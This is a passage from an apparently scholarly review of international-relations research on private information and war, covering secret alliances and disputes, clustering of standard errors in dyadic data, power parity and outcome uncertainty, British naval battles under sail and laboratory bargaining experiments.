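Uncertainty about alignments could by itself produce a link between secrecy and disputes. A government that cannot tell friends from enemies may hide its treaties, and it may also misjudge whom it can safely threaten. Periods with very uncertain alignments would then have many secret treaties and many disputes, even if no treaty caused a dispute. Most secret alliances date from 1870–1916, so comparing pairs of states with and without them partly means comparing that period with others.

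Bils and Smith also find that secret alliances weaken the deterrent value of public ones. This is a second route from secrecy to conflict, and it doesn't require both governments to overrate their chances. Italy's diplomacy suggests how this can work. Italy belonged to the Triple Alliance with Germany and Austria-Hungary, whose existence was widely known, but in 1902 it secretly assured France that it would stay neutral if France were attacked. The assurance gave France a more accurate view of the balance of power, and the Triple Alliance deterred it less because it had less to fear.

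The model also implies that publishing a secret treaty could cause some disputes while preventing others. Suppose that B's hidden treaty with C raises the yearly chance of a dispute between A and B from 2.7 to 4.3 percent. Publishing the treaty would remove that 1.6-point increase, but A would also learn that C is an adversary. If the chance of a dispute between A and C then rose from 2.7 to 5 percent, publication would cause more disputes than it prevented. Bas and Schub's estimate covers one pair of states at a time, so it cannot show which effect is larger.

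If Kuo is right that one secret treaty leads to others, a government's early choices can lock it into secrecy. Austria-Hungary fits this pattern. After the treaty of 1879, it signed secret agreements with Germany and Russia in 1881, with Serbia the same year, with Germany and Italy in 1882, and with Romania in 1883.

This partly helps the case for a causal effect. If Austria-Hungary hid its treaty with Romania because it had already hidden the others, the secrecy is little evidence that it was planning a dispute with anyone in 1883. Secrecy that follows from a state's older commitments is closer to accidental than secrecy it chooses to suit its current plans. A researcher could test whether treaties kept secret for this reason also preceded more disputes. Even then, Austria-Hungary had chosen to sign the treaty, whatever its reason for hiding it.

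In the models of *Strategic Uncertainty As a Cause of War*, secrecy and the risk of war both result from the same decision about how much to arm. The resulting uncertainty contributes to war, but it is one step in a longer process, so a researcher looking for ways to reduce the risk of war would have to ask what made secrecy worthwhile. The models also account for the large sums that states spend on keeping military secrets.

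Selection can also make secrecy look less dangerous than it is. Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa (2026), in *Learning When to Fight*, point out that if states create private information mainly when other conditions favor peace, the relationship in the data can reverse. Suppose that without secrecy the chance of a dispute is 2 percent for some pairs of states and 4 percent for the rest, and that secrecy raises it by half. If states hide treaties only from rivals in the lower-risk pairs, those pairs will have a rate of 3 percent and look safer than the rest, although secrecy made them more dangerous.

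In their own model, Gibilisco and colleagues let a state spend resources to learn its military strength in private before its rival makes an offer. War is most likely when this learning takes a moderate amount of resources, even though states then learn less, and so have less private information, than when it takes few. One reason is that the rival may make a low offer that a state would accept if it knew it was weak but may reject if it never checked its strength. Gibilisco and colleagues conclude that when states choose how much private information to have, correlations between private information and war are hard to read as evidence for or against bargaining theory. Their argument is about states learning about their own forces, but it also applies to a treaty that a government decides to hide.

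### How many independent cases are there?

A single treaty can account for a large share of the 2,000 optimistic dyad-years. Germany and Austria-Hungary were both major powers, so each formed a politically relevant pair with every other state. There were about 35 states in the 1880s, so a secret treaty between the two from 1880 to 1887 could affect about 530 dyad-years (2 allies × 33 other states × 8 years).

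Clustering standard errors by dyad (pair of states) allows the errors for France–Germany in 1885 and 1886 to be correlated. It treats the errors for France–Germany and Russia–Germany as independent, even though a change in German policy affects both pairs. *Cluster-Robust Variance Estimation for Dyadic Data* (Aronow, Samii and Assenova, 2013) presents a correction that allows for correlation between any two pairs with a member in common.

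They tried the new correction on a well-known analysis of militarized disputes by Russett and Oneal, which covers 146 states and 39,988 dyad-years between 1885 and 1991. The coefficient for whether the two states are allies is −0.595. Its standard error is 0.069 without adjusting for clustering, 0.175 with clustering by dyad, and 0.265 with the new correction. The coefficient stays the same, but its size relative to the standard error falls from nearly nine times to a little over twice.

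The problem is widespread. Carlson, Incerti and Aronow (2021), in *Dyadic Clustering in International Relations*, reanalyzed 22 studies that the journal *International Organization* published between January 2014 and January 2020. None had used the correction in its main analysis. Corrected standard errors were on average 1.74 times as large as the published ones, and 1.51 times as large in the eleven studies of security. About two-thirds of the significant results remained significant. The single key estimate in a study of alliances and conflict by Fang, Johnson and Leeds lost significance after its standard error grew by a factor of 1.69.

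Bas and Schub published in a different journal, so their study was not among the 22, and no independent replication of it seems to have appeared. As a rough estimate, if their interval allows at most for clustering by dyad, the average correction for security studies would raise their standard error from 0.13 to about 0.19. The coefficient of 0.48 would still be about two and a half times its standard error. The 95 percent interval would run from about 0.11 to 0.85, which corresponds to a yearly chance of a dispute between 3.0 and 6.1 percent. The main result would lose significance only if the correction multiplied the standard error by more than about 1.9.

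If the narrower checks also have a standard error of 0.19, which is probably too low for them, their coefficients of 0.38 and 0.36 are close to the usual threshold for significance, and the coefficient of 0.31 for allies pledged against the rival falls below it. The version of the test that best matches the theory is therefore the most likely to lose significance after the correction.

Even the corrected standard errors could be too small. Carlson and colleagues give alliance formation as an example of pairs of states with no member in common influencing each other, because two states may ally in response to an alliance between their enemies. France and Russia did this in response to the Triple Alliance. The correction also needs enough states to work well, and the number of states matters more than the number of years. In simulations by Aronow and colleagues, it was reliable with around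 50 to 100 units. The international system had about two dozen members in 1816 and about 60 in the early 1920s, and only some of them signed secret alliances.

Another approach is to reassign the treaties at random among states many times and count how often a coefficient at least as large as 0.48 occurs. Reassigning whole treaties, with all the rows each one affects, would account for the small number of cases better than any formula for standard errors. None of these methods deals with selection. If quarrelsome states are the ones that sign secret treaties, correcting the standard error gives a better measure of the coefficient's precision, but the coefficient is still a misleading estimate of the effect of secrecy.

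### How well do CINC scores measure strength?

Bas and Schub's estimates of each side's chance of winning depend on CINC scores. In *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, Carroll and Kenkel (2019) tested how well the capability ratio, which compares two states' scores, predicts who wins militarized disputes, and found that it was barely better than random guessing. They then used machine learning to build a new measure from the same underlying data, the Dispute Outcome Expectations score, which did better by an order of magnitude. CINC's six components therefore contain useful information about strength, but much of it is lost when researchers average them and take a ratio.

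This matters less for Bas and Schub than it first appears, because their test requires only that governments thought about strength in roughly the way the ratio measures it. A ratio can resemble what a minister believed and still predict winners poorly, since many disputes end without a clear winner and governments settle many on terms that already reflect the visible balance. Steel production may also have little to do with the outcome of a naval standoff.

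If governments judged strength differently, the calculation will have put some pairs in the wrong group. As with undiscovered treaties, random mistakes would usually make the effect look smaller than it is. The control for relative power is a bigger concern, because if CINC scores miss much of what rivals could see, the regression has not held visible strength constant. Some of the apparent effect of secret allies may then be due to visible strength. The choice of measure can change a conclusion. Carroll and Kenkel got a different result when they reran Reed and colleagues' 2008 study with their own score.

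Adding up allies' scores may also overstate their combined strength. According to PoliSciData's *Coalition Strength Depends on Effort, Not Just Military Size*, Kenkel and Ramsay argue that a coalition is weaker than the sum of its members because partners leave some of the fighting to each other. In the earlier example, A has a score of 0.10, B has 0.08 and B's secret ally C has 0.06. With the allowance for unknown allies, the pair counts as optimistic as long as C contributes at least a third of its strength. The classification is therefore fairly safe when the ally is as large as C, but an ally with a score of 0.025 would have to contribute about four-fifths of its strength.

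### The Bosnian crisis and the treaty of 1879

Austria-Hungary annexed Bosnia in October 1908. Serbia protested, with Russian support, and the crisis lasted until March 1909, when Russia accepted the annexation under German pressure. Bas and Schub use the crisis to illustrate their argument, but Germany's alliance with Austria-Hungary was already publicly known by then.

The two governments had concluded the treaty on October 7, 1879. On November 4, the German emperor told the Tsar about it in a private letter, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Dual Alliance with Austria (October 7, 1879)*. Germany published part of the text in its official gazette on February 3, 1888. When the crisis began, the target of the alliance had therefore known about it for almost 29 years, and its main terms had been public for 20.

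According to the report in *Austro-German Alliance*, the treaty was published to dispel doubts about its character and as a last warning to Russia. The report also mentions the Triple Alliance as common knowledge, but wrongly describes it as the same treaty with Italy added. The actual terms, which dealt largely with France, stayed secret until the First World War. A rival could therefore know that an alliance existed and still be wrong about when it applied, which a simple division into secret and public treaties does not capture.

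If a researcher kept coding the treaty as secret from 1888 to 1914, when there were about 40 states, the error could affect nearly 2,000 dyad-years (2 × 38 × 26), about as many as the entire optimistic group. Even a partial error of this kind would mean that many of the supposedly hidden allies were publicly known. The problem is smaller before 1888, when Russia's pairs with Germany and Austria-Hungary contribute only 16 dyad-years (1880 to 1887), although these are among the pairs in which the ally was pledged against the rival.

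Russia did lack one important piece of information in 1908, which was what Germany would do if Austria-Hungary invaded Serbia and Russia then intervened. The treaty covered a Russian attack but left this case open. In January 1909 the chief of the German general staff privately assured his Austrian counterpart that Germany would mobilize if Russia did. Anyone could read the treaty, but this assurance about Germany's will to fight was private, and a data set built from treaty texts cannot capture it. Russia backed down once Germany had made its position plain, as Fearon's theory would predict, but it was still recovering from its defeat by Japan and might have backed down anyway.

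## Does uncertainty about who would win make states bolder or more cautious?

A secret alliance gives one government information that the other lacks, but in many crises neither government knows which other states would fight or how well its own army would perform. Two statistical studies seem to disagree about how this kind of uncertainty affects conflict. Reed (2003), in *Information, Power, and War*, finds that conflict is more likely between states of nearly equal strength, and attributes this to uncertainty. Bas and Schub, in *How Uncertainty about War Outcomes Affects War Onset*, find that disputes are rarer when the outcome of a war is harder to predict, as it is when many states have similar strength.

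The disagreement is much older than either study. According to *Measuring the ‘balances of power’* (2009), some theorists thought doubt about victory would inhibit war, some thought it would invite war, and others seemed to argue first one and then the other. Balance-of-power theory holds that equal states deter each other because neither can count on winning, while power transition theory holds that war is most likely when a rising state catches up with a dominant one.

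### Why equal strength might be dangerous

Reed's model resembles the earlier example in which A makes one offer and B accepts it or fights. According to Fey's *Learning to Fight* (2015), B knows the true odds of winning, A does not, and both know what a war would cost. Reed shows that war becomes less likely if A's beliefs about those odds are less spread out around the same average.

Suppose again that the prize is worth 100 and that war costs each side 10. A thinks its chance of winning lies somewhere in a range centered on 0.50, with every value in the range equally likely. The table shows what A does as the range widens.

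| Possible values of A's chance | Share A demands | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|
| exactly 0.50 | 60 | 0 |
| 0.45–0.55 | 55 | 0 |
| 0.40–0.60 | 50 | 0 |
| 0.35–0.65 | 55 | 33% |
| 0.30–0.70 | 60 | 50% |
| 0.20–0.80 | 70 | 67% |
| 0–1 | 90 | 80% |

In every row, A thinks the two sides are equally likely to win. As the range widens, A at first becomes more cautious, lowering its demand to a level that even the strongest possible B would accept. Beyond a range of 0.40–0.60, A would lose more by satisfying the strongest B than it would gain by avoiding the risk of war, so it raises its demand and accepts that risk. Taylor (2024), in *Peace in the Face of Uncertainty*, finds the same turning point in a model of a government that divides resources with an opposing group of unknown military power. As uncertainty grows, the government at first keeps less for itself, then more.

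Once the range is wider than the combined costs of war (0.20 here), the chance of war in this example is

1 − (combined costs / width of the range).

A's average estimate does not appear in this formula, so a range of 0.60–0.80 for its chance of winning carries the same risk of war as a range of 0.40–0.60. Equality matters only because probabilities must lie between 0 and 1. A range centered on 0.50 can stretch from 0 to 1, which gives an 80 percent chance of war. The widest range centered on 0.80 is 0.60–1.00, which gives 50 percent, and the widest centered on 0.90 is 0.80–1.00, which gives none. Power parity therefore allows the most hidden strength but does not create it, so two equal states that knew each other's armies well would be in the top row.

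Reed's result about the spread of beliefs also assumes that A's average estimate stays fixed, but most events that change A's uncertainty change that estimate too. Fey works out what happens if A starts in the bottom row and then sees the result of one skirmish. The better A's chances in a full war, the more likely it is to win the skirmish. Either result reduces the variance of A's beliefs by a third. With the costs used here, a defeat leads A to cut its demand from 90 to 70, yet the chance of war rises from 80 to 84 percent because B is now likely to be strong enough to refuse even that. A victory lowers the chance of war to 67 percent. Victory and defeat are equally likely, so in this case the information lowers the chance of war to about 76 percent on average, even though a defeat raises it.

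### What Reed's statistical test can show

Reed took up Gartzke's idea that private information ends up in the error term, the part of the outcome that a regression leaves unexplained. Ordinary regressions for yes-or-no outcomes assume that the error varies equally for every pair of states. Reed used a heteroskedastic probit, which lets the variance differ between pairs, and examined whether it grew as states approached parity in power. He concluded that information asymmetries are greatest near parity and that they make conflict more likely.

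In this kind of model, the probability of a dispute is

P = Φ(v / σ),

where v is a pair's tendency to fight given its measured traits, σ is the size of the unexplained part, and Φ turns the result into a probability using the normal curve. For most pairs v is well below zero, because disputes are rare. If v is −2 and σ is 1, the probability is 2.3 percent. Raising σ to 1.25 increases it to 5.5 percent.

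Raising v from −2 to −1.6 and leaving σ at 1 also gives 5.5 percent. In that case equal states would be more inclined to fight for some reason that need not involve hidden information. The two explanations differ only in how the effect varies between pairs. For a very peaceful pair with v at −3, the larger σ raises the probability from 0.13 to 0.82 percent, while adding 0.4 to v raises it to 0.47 percent. Detecting such a difference takes a great deal of data, and leaving out an important cause of conflict can produce a similar pattern. Reed's analysis is therefore better evidence that parity is associated with conflict than that hidden information explains the association.

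### How Bas and Schub measure outcome uncertainty

Bas and Schub consider the relative strength of two states an imprecise and theoretically inappropriate measure of uncertainty about who would win a war. Two equal states may have little doubt about the result if one has a powerful friend nearby, while a war between unequal states may be hard to predict if a third state could rescue the weaker one. Bas and Schub's own measure covers any number of states.

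The calculation starts with the states that might join a conflict between two disputants. According to Chicago Policy Review's *When Does War Transpire?*, a summary of the article, the system-wide version includes all states relevant to that potential conflict. A regional version divides the world into five regions, including Europe and the Americas, and counts every state in the disputants' region, every major power, and any state that borders either disputant.

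The measure then factors in how strength is spread among these states and gives powerful states more weight because they add more to the overall uncertainty. It is highest in a multipolar system, one with several major powers, when those powers are equally strong.

A simplified example with two systems of four states each shows why. In the first system, every state holds 25 percent of all capabilities. In the second, one state holds 70 percent and the other three hold 10 percent each. When two states fight in either system, each outsider is equally likely to help one side, help the other or stay out. A side's chance of winning equals its share of the participants' combined capabilities.

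| System | Who fights | Average chance for the stronger state | Its chance in the worst and best cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four equal states | any two | 0.50 | 0.25–0.75 |
| One dominant state | dominant against small | 0.82 | 0.70–0.90 |
| One dominant state | two small states | 0.50 (neither is stronger) | 0.10–0.90 |

The dominant state has little reason to hesitate because it can expect to win whatever the others do, but when states are equally strong, any outsider that joins the war can change the result.

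The last row shows why the weights matter. A system with one dominant state and many small ones contains many pairs of small states, and a war between two small states is very hard to predict because it depends on what the dominant state does. The score is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of winning, and is scaled so that an even chance scores 100 and a certain victory scores zero. A war between the dominant state and a small one scores 58. The simple average over all six pairs in that system is 79. If each pair is instead weighted by its combined strength, the three pairs that include the dominant state make up 80 percent of the total weight, and the average falls to 67. The system of equals scores 100 under both methods.

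### How large is the calming effect?

Chicago Policy Review reports that, at the system level, as uncertainty rises from the 10th to the 90th percentile, the probability of conflict falls from 15.6 to 9.7 percent and the expected number of conflicts per year falls from around 11 to less than one. The conflicts are militarized interstate disputes, counted in the year they began.

These figures are hard to reconcile. A fall from 15.6 to 9.7 percent is a 38 percent reduction, which would cut 11 disputes a year to about seven. The percentages are also too high for ordinary pairs of states. In the secret-alliance study, about 230 pairs had a yearly dispute rate of 2.7 percent. At 15.6 percent, they would have had about 36 disputes a year. The 15.6 percent presumably describes an unusually dispute-prone pair, such as two neighboring rivals.

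The proportional change is therefore more informative than the levels. A large increase in outcome uncertainty lowers the odds of a dispute by about 42 percent, which would reduce a starting risk of 2.7 percent to about 1.6 percent. Optimism about secret allies raised the risk for such a pair to 4.3 percent. On these figures, the two effects are opposite in direction and nearly equal in proportion.

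The result for yearly totals may be due in large part to growth in the number of states, from about two dozen in 1816 to nearly 200 today, because more states can have more disputes. Several European powers of comparable strength dominated much of the nineteenth century, when there were few states, while two superpowers dominated the Cold War, when there were many. Comparing years of high and low uncertainty therefore partly means comparing small systems with large ones. The control variables that Chicago Policy Review lists (proximity, regime type, rivalry, existing alliances and a shared border) describe pairs of states, so they would not remove this difference.

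The data also contain few independent observations. A system-wide score has one value per year, so two centuries provide about 200 values, and each is close to the one before because the distribution of power changes slowly.

At the regional level, the same increase in uncertainty reduces the expected number of disputes per year to about a quarter. The association with the probability of a dispute is negative overall but not statistically significant in some versions, which Chicago Policy Review attributes to a suspected error in the form of the statistical model. Because Europe and the Americas can have different regional scores in the same year, a researcher can compare them and rule out the influence of anything that affected the whole world that year. But the regions differ in many other ways, so this comparison would work best if it followed changes within each region.

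### How both findings can hold

A state can gain hidden strength without making the outcome of a war much more or less uncertain. In the earlier secret-alliance example, B's hidden ally reduces A's true chance of winning from about 0.56 to 0.42, but both figures are close to even, so the war is about as hard to predict as before. The two governments' estimates of their own chances, however, now add up to 1.14 instead of 1.00, because A still estimates 0.56 while B, knowing about its ally, estimates 0.58. Bas and Schub's two 2016 studies can therefore both be right that hidden allies make disputes more common and that shared doubt about who would win makes them rarer.

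In the simplest bargaining model, shared doubt about who would win should not by itself affect the chance of war. To explain why it would make states more cautious, a theory has to add something, and the obvious candidate is dislike of risk. Suppose that two leaders are dividing a prize worth 100, that the winner of a war would take all of it, and that each leader's satisfaction grows with the square root of what they get. Ignoring the costs of war, each would accept 25 for certain instead of an even chance of winning, so at even odds any split from 25–75 to 75–25 satisfies both. If one side has a 0.9 chance of winning, war is worth 81 to it and 1 to its rival, and the bargaining range shrinks from 50 to 18. The amount that each leader subtracts for risk is 100 × p(1 − p), where p is the chance of winning, and it is largest at even odds. Uncertainty about the outcome therefore widens the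 bargaining range, which leaves room for larger misjudgments before bargaining fails.

The effect reverses if leaders enjoy risk. A leader whose satisfaction grows with the square of the prize values an even chance of winning 100 at about 71. Two such leaders would want about 141 between them, more than the 100 available, and would settle only if they expected a very destructive war. If their chances of winning were 0.9 and 0.1, they would want about 127, so even odds are more dangerous for them than uneven ones. Huth, Bennett and Gelpi (1992), in *System Uncertainty, Risk Propensity, and International Conflict among the Great Powers*, argued that the effect of uncertainty depends in this way on leaders' attitudes to risk. Bas and Schub claim only that states are prudent on average, so their estimate could combine many cautious governments with a few reckless ones that might account for a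 large share of wars.

Shared doubt may also turn into private information, as it does in Gibilisco and colleagues' model when a state secretly learns its own strength. If that strength affects who would win, greater initial doubt leads to more war. The relationship can reverse only if the doubt is large and mostly concerns the state's own costs of fighting. This seems to contradict the finding that uncertainty about the outcome makes states more cautious, but the effect depends largely on whether a government can resolve the doubt on its own. A government can test its army in an exercise, but it has fewer ways to find out whether a third state would join a war. One way is to ask, as Austria-Hungary did in January 1909, when it learned privately what Germany would do while Russia still did not know.

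### Is parity a good stand-in for uncertainty?

Equal pairs of states differ from unequal ones in several ways besides what they know about each other, including size. Powerful states have more reasons and more means to quarrel. *Gravitating toward War* argues that conflict is more strongly linked to the size of states and the distance between them than to any other factor identified in studies of pairs. It finds that most of these studies don't account for size properly. Unequal pairs look less prone to conflict when studies measure relative strength, but power itself raises the risk. When a state arms to escape parity, its added power therefore works against any calming effect of the imbalance.

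The usual way of choosing pairs can add to the problem. In samples of politically relevant dyads, many of the unequal pairs consist of a major power and a small, distant state with which it has little to dispute, such as Britain and Paraguay. The equal pairs are more often neighbors or two major powers, such as France and Germany. Controls for distance and major-power status help only if they capture these differences well.

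Parity is also common when one state is overtaking another, and the commitment problem could then cause a war even if each side knew the other's strength exactly. A state that is much weaker than its rival may also give in to a demand before the rival threatens force, which makes unequal pairs look more peaceful in the records.

Irajpanah (2023), in *Power, Uncertainty, and War Duration*, checked this more directly by studying 188 National Intelligence Estimates, formal assessments by US intelligence agencies. She used sentiment analysis, which scores texts by the kind of words they contain, and a topic model, which sorts them by subject with the help of chosen keywords. Analysts were at least as uncertain about adversaries of similar strength as about much weaker ones, and saw the similarly strong ones as more threatening.

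This gives Reed's claim only a little support, since "at least as uncertain" leaves open that there is no difference. Irajpanah herself takes bargaining theory to imply the opposite, that unequal adversaries should create more uncertainty. There is a case for that view too, since the United States could be sure that it was stronger than North Vietnam and still badly misjudge how long North Vietnam would fight. Because Reed and Irajpanah draw opposite predictions about parity from bargaining theory, a correlation between parity and conflict is weak evidence for the theory.

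The documents also reflect the position of one country, which had only one rival of comparable strength for most of the Cold War. Anything that made the Soviet Union hard to assess, such as its secrecy, would therefore look in the data like a trait of equally strong adversaries in general. In *The Determinants of Uncertainty in International Relations*, Kaplow and Gartzke (2021) built new measures of uncertainty about military power to study what causes it. They expect it to depend on both the state being assessed and the wider strategic environment, and note that earlier research offers little guidance on its sources.

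Conrad (2017), in *How Democratic Alliances Solve the Power Parity Problem*, found that equal power between rivals was less dangerous when states had democratic allies. He argues that such alliances make it clearer how a war would go. This fits the idea that parity is dangerous because of uncertainty, but it fits less well with Bas and Schub's theory, in which doubt about what outsiders will do keeps states cautious. Under that theory, clearer commitments should remove a reason for restraint. The two findings are compatible if democratic alliances mainly correct disagreements between the rivals, or if democratic allies simply deter attacks. Telling these explanations apart would require a measure of what each rival expected the allies to do.

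### Do leaders notice how uncertain they are?

Outcome uncertainty can make a leader cautious only if the leader is aware of it. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) assessed about 2,000 national security officials and found them overconfident, with the same biases that are common in the general public. Two minutes of training significantly improved their judgments. Untrained officials may therefore treat a very uncertain war as fairly predictable, which would weaken any calming effect. Irajpanah's documents have the same limitation, because they record how uncertain analysts felt, which may differ from how uncertain they should have been.

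In a study of Cold War crises, Schub distinguishes justified from unjustified certainty. Certainty about an opponent's military makes peace more likely when the available information supports that certainty. But leaders and advisers often overstate how precise their information is, and greater certainty can then make war more likely. Schub argues that such errors are most common when a government leaves the officials in charge of diplomacy out of its assessments, and when its leader has no combat experience.

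Ukraine's behavior before the Russian invasion of February 2022 illustrates how doubt about outside help can restrain a state. As Russian forces gathered near its border in 2021, Ukraine limited its November exercises to 8,500 troops. It did not mobilize, and its leaders publicly played down American warnings. Western governments had offered no security guarantees. President Volodymyr Zelensky later recalled that when foreign officials warned him of an invasion, he asked whether they would supply aircraft and air defenses, and they replied that Ukraine was not a member of NATO. A weaker state that might have to fight alone had good reason not to provoke Russia while there was still a chance of avoiding war.

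Ukraine also had reasons for restraint other than doubt about Western support. Zelensky estimated that open warnings would have cost the economy $7 billion a month. Ukrainian leaders feared a coup or a limited attack more than a full invasion, and they knew that Russia had used Georgia's shelling of South Ossetia in 2008 as grounds for war. At least one senior intelligence official did not believe Russia would attack until hours before it did. One case cannot show how much of Ukraine's restraint came from doubt about Western support.

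Ukraine's restraint could not keep the peace, because the decision to invade was Russia's. Russian leaders were also uncertain about Western help for Ukraine, but this would have held them back only if they thought such help could change the result. The chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff predicted that Russia would take Kyiv in about 72 hours. If Russian leaders expected something similar, doubt about the outcome would have done little to make them cautious.

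## What do naval battles and laboratory experiments show?

Beliefs about strength are hard to recover even when the archives are open. After nearly a century of research, historians still disagree about whether German leaders in 1914 expected a quick victory in the west. Lindsey (2016), in *Essays on Information and Conflict*, gives this example and avoids the problem by studying naval battles, for which the theory makes a prediction about who wins. In laboratory experiments, the researcher instead decides what each player knows about the other and then counts how often they fight.

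### Why visible strength might not predict the winner

In the age of sail, an admiral who met an enemy fleet could usually try to sail away. By retreating, he gave up only a stretch of open water, which the enemy would soon leave too. Navies used much the same technology, so even a slower fleet could hope that a change in the wind would help it escape. Governments mostly approved of caution. Peter the Great, for example, ordered his commanders to avoid battle unless they were a third stronger than the enemy.

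Suppose two admirals can count each other's guns, but each knows more than the other about the state of his own crews and ships. Fleet A's strength is equally likely to be anything from 10 to 30, with an average of 20. Fleet B's is equally likely to be anything from 5 to 25, with an average of 15. In Lindsey's model, an admiral's payoff from a battle is his fleet's strength minus the enemy's, minus a penalty for fighting. If there is no penalty for either fighting or fleeing, A's admiral should fight when his fleet's strength is above 15, B's average, and B's admiral should fight only when his fleet's strength is above 20, A's average.

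In battles that both fleets choose, A's strength therefore averages 22.5 (halfway between 15 and 30), and so does B's (halfway between 20 and 25). A looked a third stronger, but B stayed only because it knew of an advantage that made up for having fewer guns.

If B is guarding a convoy and cannot leave, A still fights only when its strength is above 15, but B has to fight whatever its strength. The table shows A's average lead in the battles that take place.

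| Average strengths of A and B | A's lead if both could leave | A's lead if only A could leave |
|---|---|---|
| 20 and 15 | 0 | 7.5 |
| 15 and 15 | 0 | 5 |
| 15 and 20 | 0 | 2.5 |

When only one fleet can choose whether to fight, it should usually win, even if it looks weaker, and its margin should grow with its visible advantage. Lindsey expects visible strength to matter in chases too, where one fleet flees and the other catches it. With the strengths in the top row and a 50% chance of escape, A would be the pursuer in nine out of ten chases.

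The exact zeros depend on how strength varies. Lindsey assumes only that strengths have a known average and cannot be negative. He uses the least informative distribution that fits those assumptions, and it also gives zero. If strengths instead followed bell curves of equal width, the fleet that looked weaker would be slightly stronger on average in the battles that both sides chose. In each case, gun counts should predict the winner poorly.

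Fey and Ramsay's argument that mutual optimism cannot cause war assumes that either side can be certain of avoiding a fight, but fleets could not. Suppose fleet A has an even chance of catching fleet B if B flees, and of escaping if B pursues. Choosing to fight rather than flee then raises the chance of a battle from 50 to 100 percent if B wants to fight, and from zero to 50 percent if B flees. The increase is 50 percentage points in both cases, so A has no reason to assume that it is facing a strong B. This is a practical example of Slantchev and Tarar's reply to Fey and Ramsay.

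### Ninety-two British battles

Lindsey collected 92 battles that the British navy fought between 1650 and 1833 with at least four ships on each side. In 34 of them, both fleets could have tried to leave but chose to fight. Another 20 were chases. In the remaining 38, at least one fleet had no real choice, usually because it was guarding a valuable convoy or had no way out.

Two of these 38 fleets had orders to fight whatever the odds. Before the Battle of Beachy Head in 1690, the Earl of Torrington had 56 English and Dutch ships against 75 French ones, and his officers all agreed to retire. The Queen ordered him to fight, and he complied only after a five-hour council of war. The French won a crushing victory, and a court martial acquitted Torrington.

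Lindsey measured visible strength as a fleet's share of all the guns present, or its share of the ships when gun counts were missing. In chases and battles where only one side could leave, the fleet that chose to fight took about five more ships than it lost, on average. A 10-percentage-point larger share of the guns was associated with capturing or sinking 15 percentage points more of the enemy's ships. When both fleets had chosen to fight, the same advantage was associated with only about one percentage point more.

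The difference between the two kinds of battle is statistically significant, but the estimate for battles that both sides chose is imprecise. Lindsey's standard errors imply a range from about −7 to +9 points, so visible strength could still have mattered a good deal in those battles. In the abstract of his later journal article, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *British naval commanders were somewhat rational in avoiding battles*, he describes the result more safely, saying that visible strength was "substantially less predictive" in such battles.

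A more serious problem is that fleets lost few ships in battles that both sides chose to fight. Lindsey's estimates imply that two fleets with equal guns would each lose only 3 or 4 percent of their ships in these battles, compared with about 23 percent in the others. With so few losses, there was little for gun counts to predict. Hidden strength need not explain the low losses, because a fleet that could sail away before a battle could often break off once it began to lose.

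Historians' verdicts offer a partial check, because a battle can have a clear winner even if few ships sink. Lindsey scored them on a five-point scale from decisive British defeat to decisive British victory. Visible strength again predicted these scores less well in battles that both fleets had chosen to fight than in other battles, but the difference was not statistically significant. It was also not significant when he counted ships lost without adjusting for fleet size.

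Gun counts could also fail to predict winners because they measure strength badly. Lindsey answers that they predicted winners well when only one fleet could leave. This is a good answer, but the battles that both sides chose may have been more even, and measurement errors of the same size would matter more in an even battle.

Retreat could also bring punishment. In 1757 Britain executed Admiral John Byng after a court martial found that he had failed to do his utmost against the French at Minorca. In Lindsey's model, a penalty for retreat makes fleets more willing to fight but does not by itself make gun counts a better predictor of the winner. The penalty would affect the test if it depended on the visible balance of forces, for example if running from a smaller fleet was more shameful than running from a larger one.

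The finding that fleets able to choose whether to fight usually won is firmer, and it bears on Blainey's view that leaders go to war out of self-deception. Admirals who badly overrated their own fleets would have lost many of the battles they chose. The secret-alliance data cannot separate well-founded optimism from self-deception in this way. As Lindsey points out, a state with a secret ally may judge the military balance correctly while its rival does not, but it may also overrate its ally's value.

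### From battles to wars

Lindsey argues that these decisions resemble decisions for war, since senior leaders made them and the stakes were high. At least a third of the battles caused more than 1,000 casualties. A minor French victory off the Chesapeake in 1781 led to the British surrender at Yorktown and to American independence.

However, most of the battles took place in wars that had already begun, and the admirals did not bargain. In the theory of war, a visibly weaker state offers better terms and so avoids a fight. A weaker fleet could have surrendered a few ships in return for safe passage for the rest, but neither side could have enforced such a deal, and Lindsey knows of no case. The battles therefore test whether private information can lead two sides to fight when both could leave with little loss, but not whether it prevents governments from agreeing on terms, or whether the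 incentive to misrepresent stops them from sharing what they know.

A government also loses more by backing down in a crisis than a fleet does by leaving a battle, because it usually gives up some of what is in dispute. An army that retreats may likewise lose territory and a strong defensive position, so it may fight even when it expects to lose. Lindsey chose naval battles partly because they lack this complication. His results are evidence that hidden strength can cause fighting without a commitment problem, but they do not measure how many wars hidden strength causes when a commitment problem is also present.

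### Shifting power in the laboratory

*Rationalist Experiments on War* (Quek 2015) studied private information and the commitment problem in one bargaining game. Random assignment to conditions removed the selection problem that affects the treaty data. Quek's doctoral thesis, *Rationalist Causes of War* (2013), describes the experiment more fully. The players were 70 Harvard students, who earned an average of $19.87 for about an hour.

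Each player took the role of a national leader dividing 10 points with another leader. In the first stage, the two countries, A and B, were equally strong. A demanded a share, and B either agreed or fought. In a war at this stage, each side got 5 points but lost 2 by fighting, which left it with 3. If B agreed, A became stronger and the game moved to a second stage, in which a war would leave A with 5 points and B with 1.

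In half the rounds, the computer held A to its first demand. In the others, A could raise the demand in the second stage, which created a commitment problem. B could expect to receive only 1 or 2 points by waiting, so it did better by fighting at once for 3 points. Half the players knew that both sides' cost of war was 2. The others knew only their own cost and were told that the computer would assign their opponent a cost of 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4. The table shows how often the game ended in war.

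| | Both costs known | Opponent's cost unknown |
|---|---|---|
| A could not change its demand | 17% | 23% |
| A could change its demand | 63% | 55% |

The commitment problem roughly tripled the rate of war, from 20 to 59 percent overall. When the game reached the second stage and A was free to raise its demand, A did so 93 percent of the time. Most players in B's position anticipated this, since 89 percent of the wars in these rounds began in the first stage. When Quek switched the rules halfway through, the rate of war rose from 22 to 67 percent among players who now faced a commitment problem and fell from 63 to 25 percent among those who no longer did.

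Private information made no significant difference to the overall rate of war, which was 39 percent when players did not know their opponent's cost and 40 percent when they did.

### Does the second result count against the theory?

*Rationalist Experiments on War* can test whether hidden costs make war more likely only in the rounds where player A could not change its demand. In the other rounds, the theory predicted certain war even when all costs were known, as Quek shows in the supplement, so hiding the costs could not raise the predicted rate.

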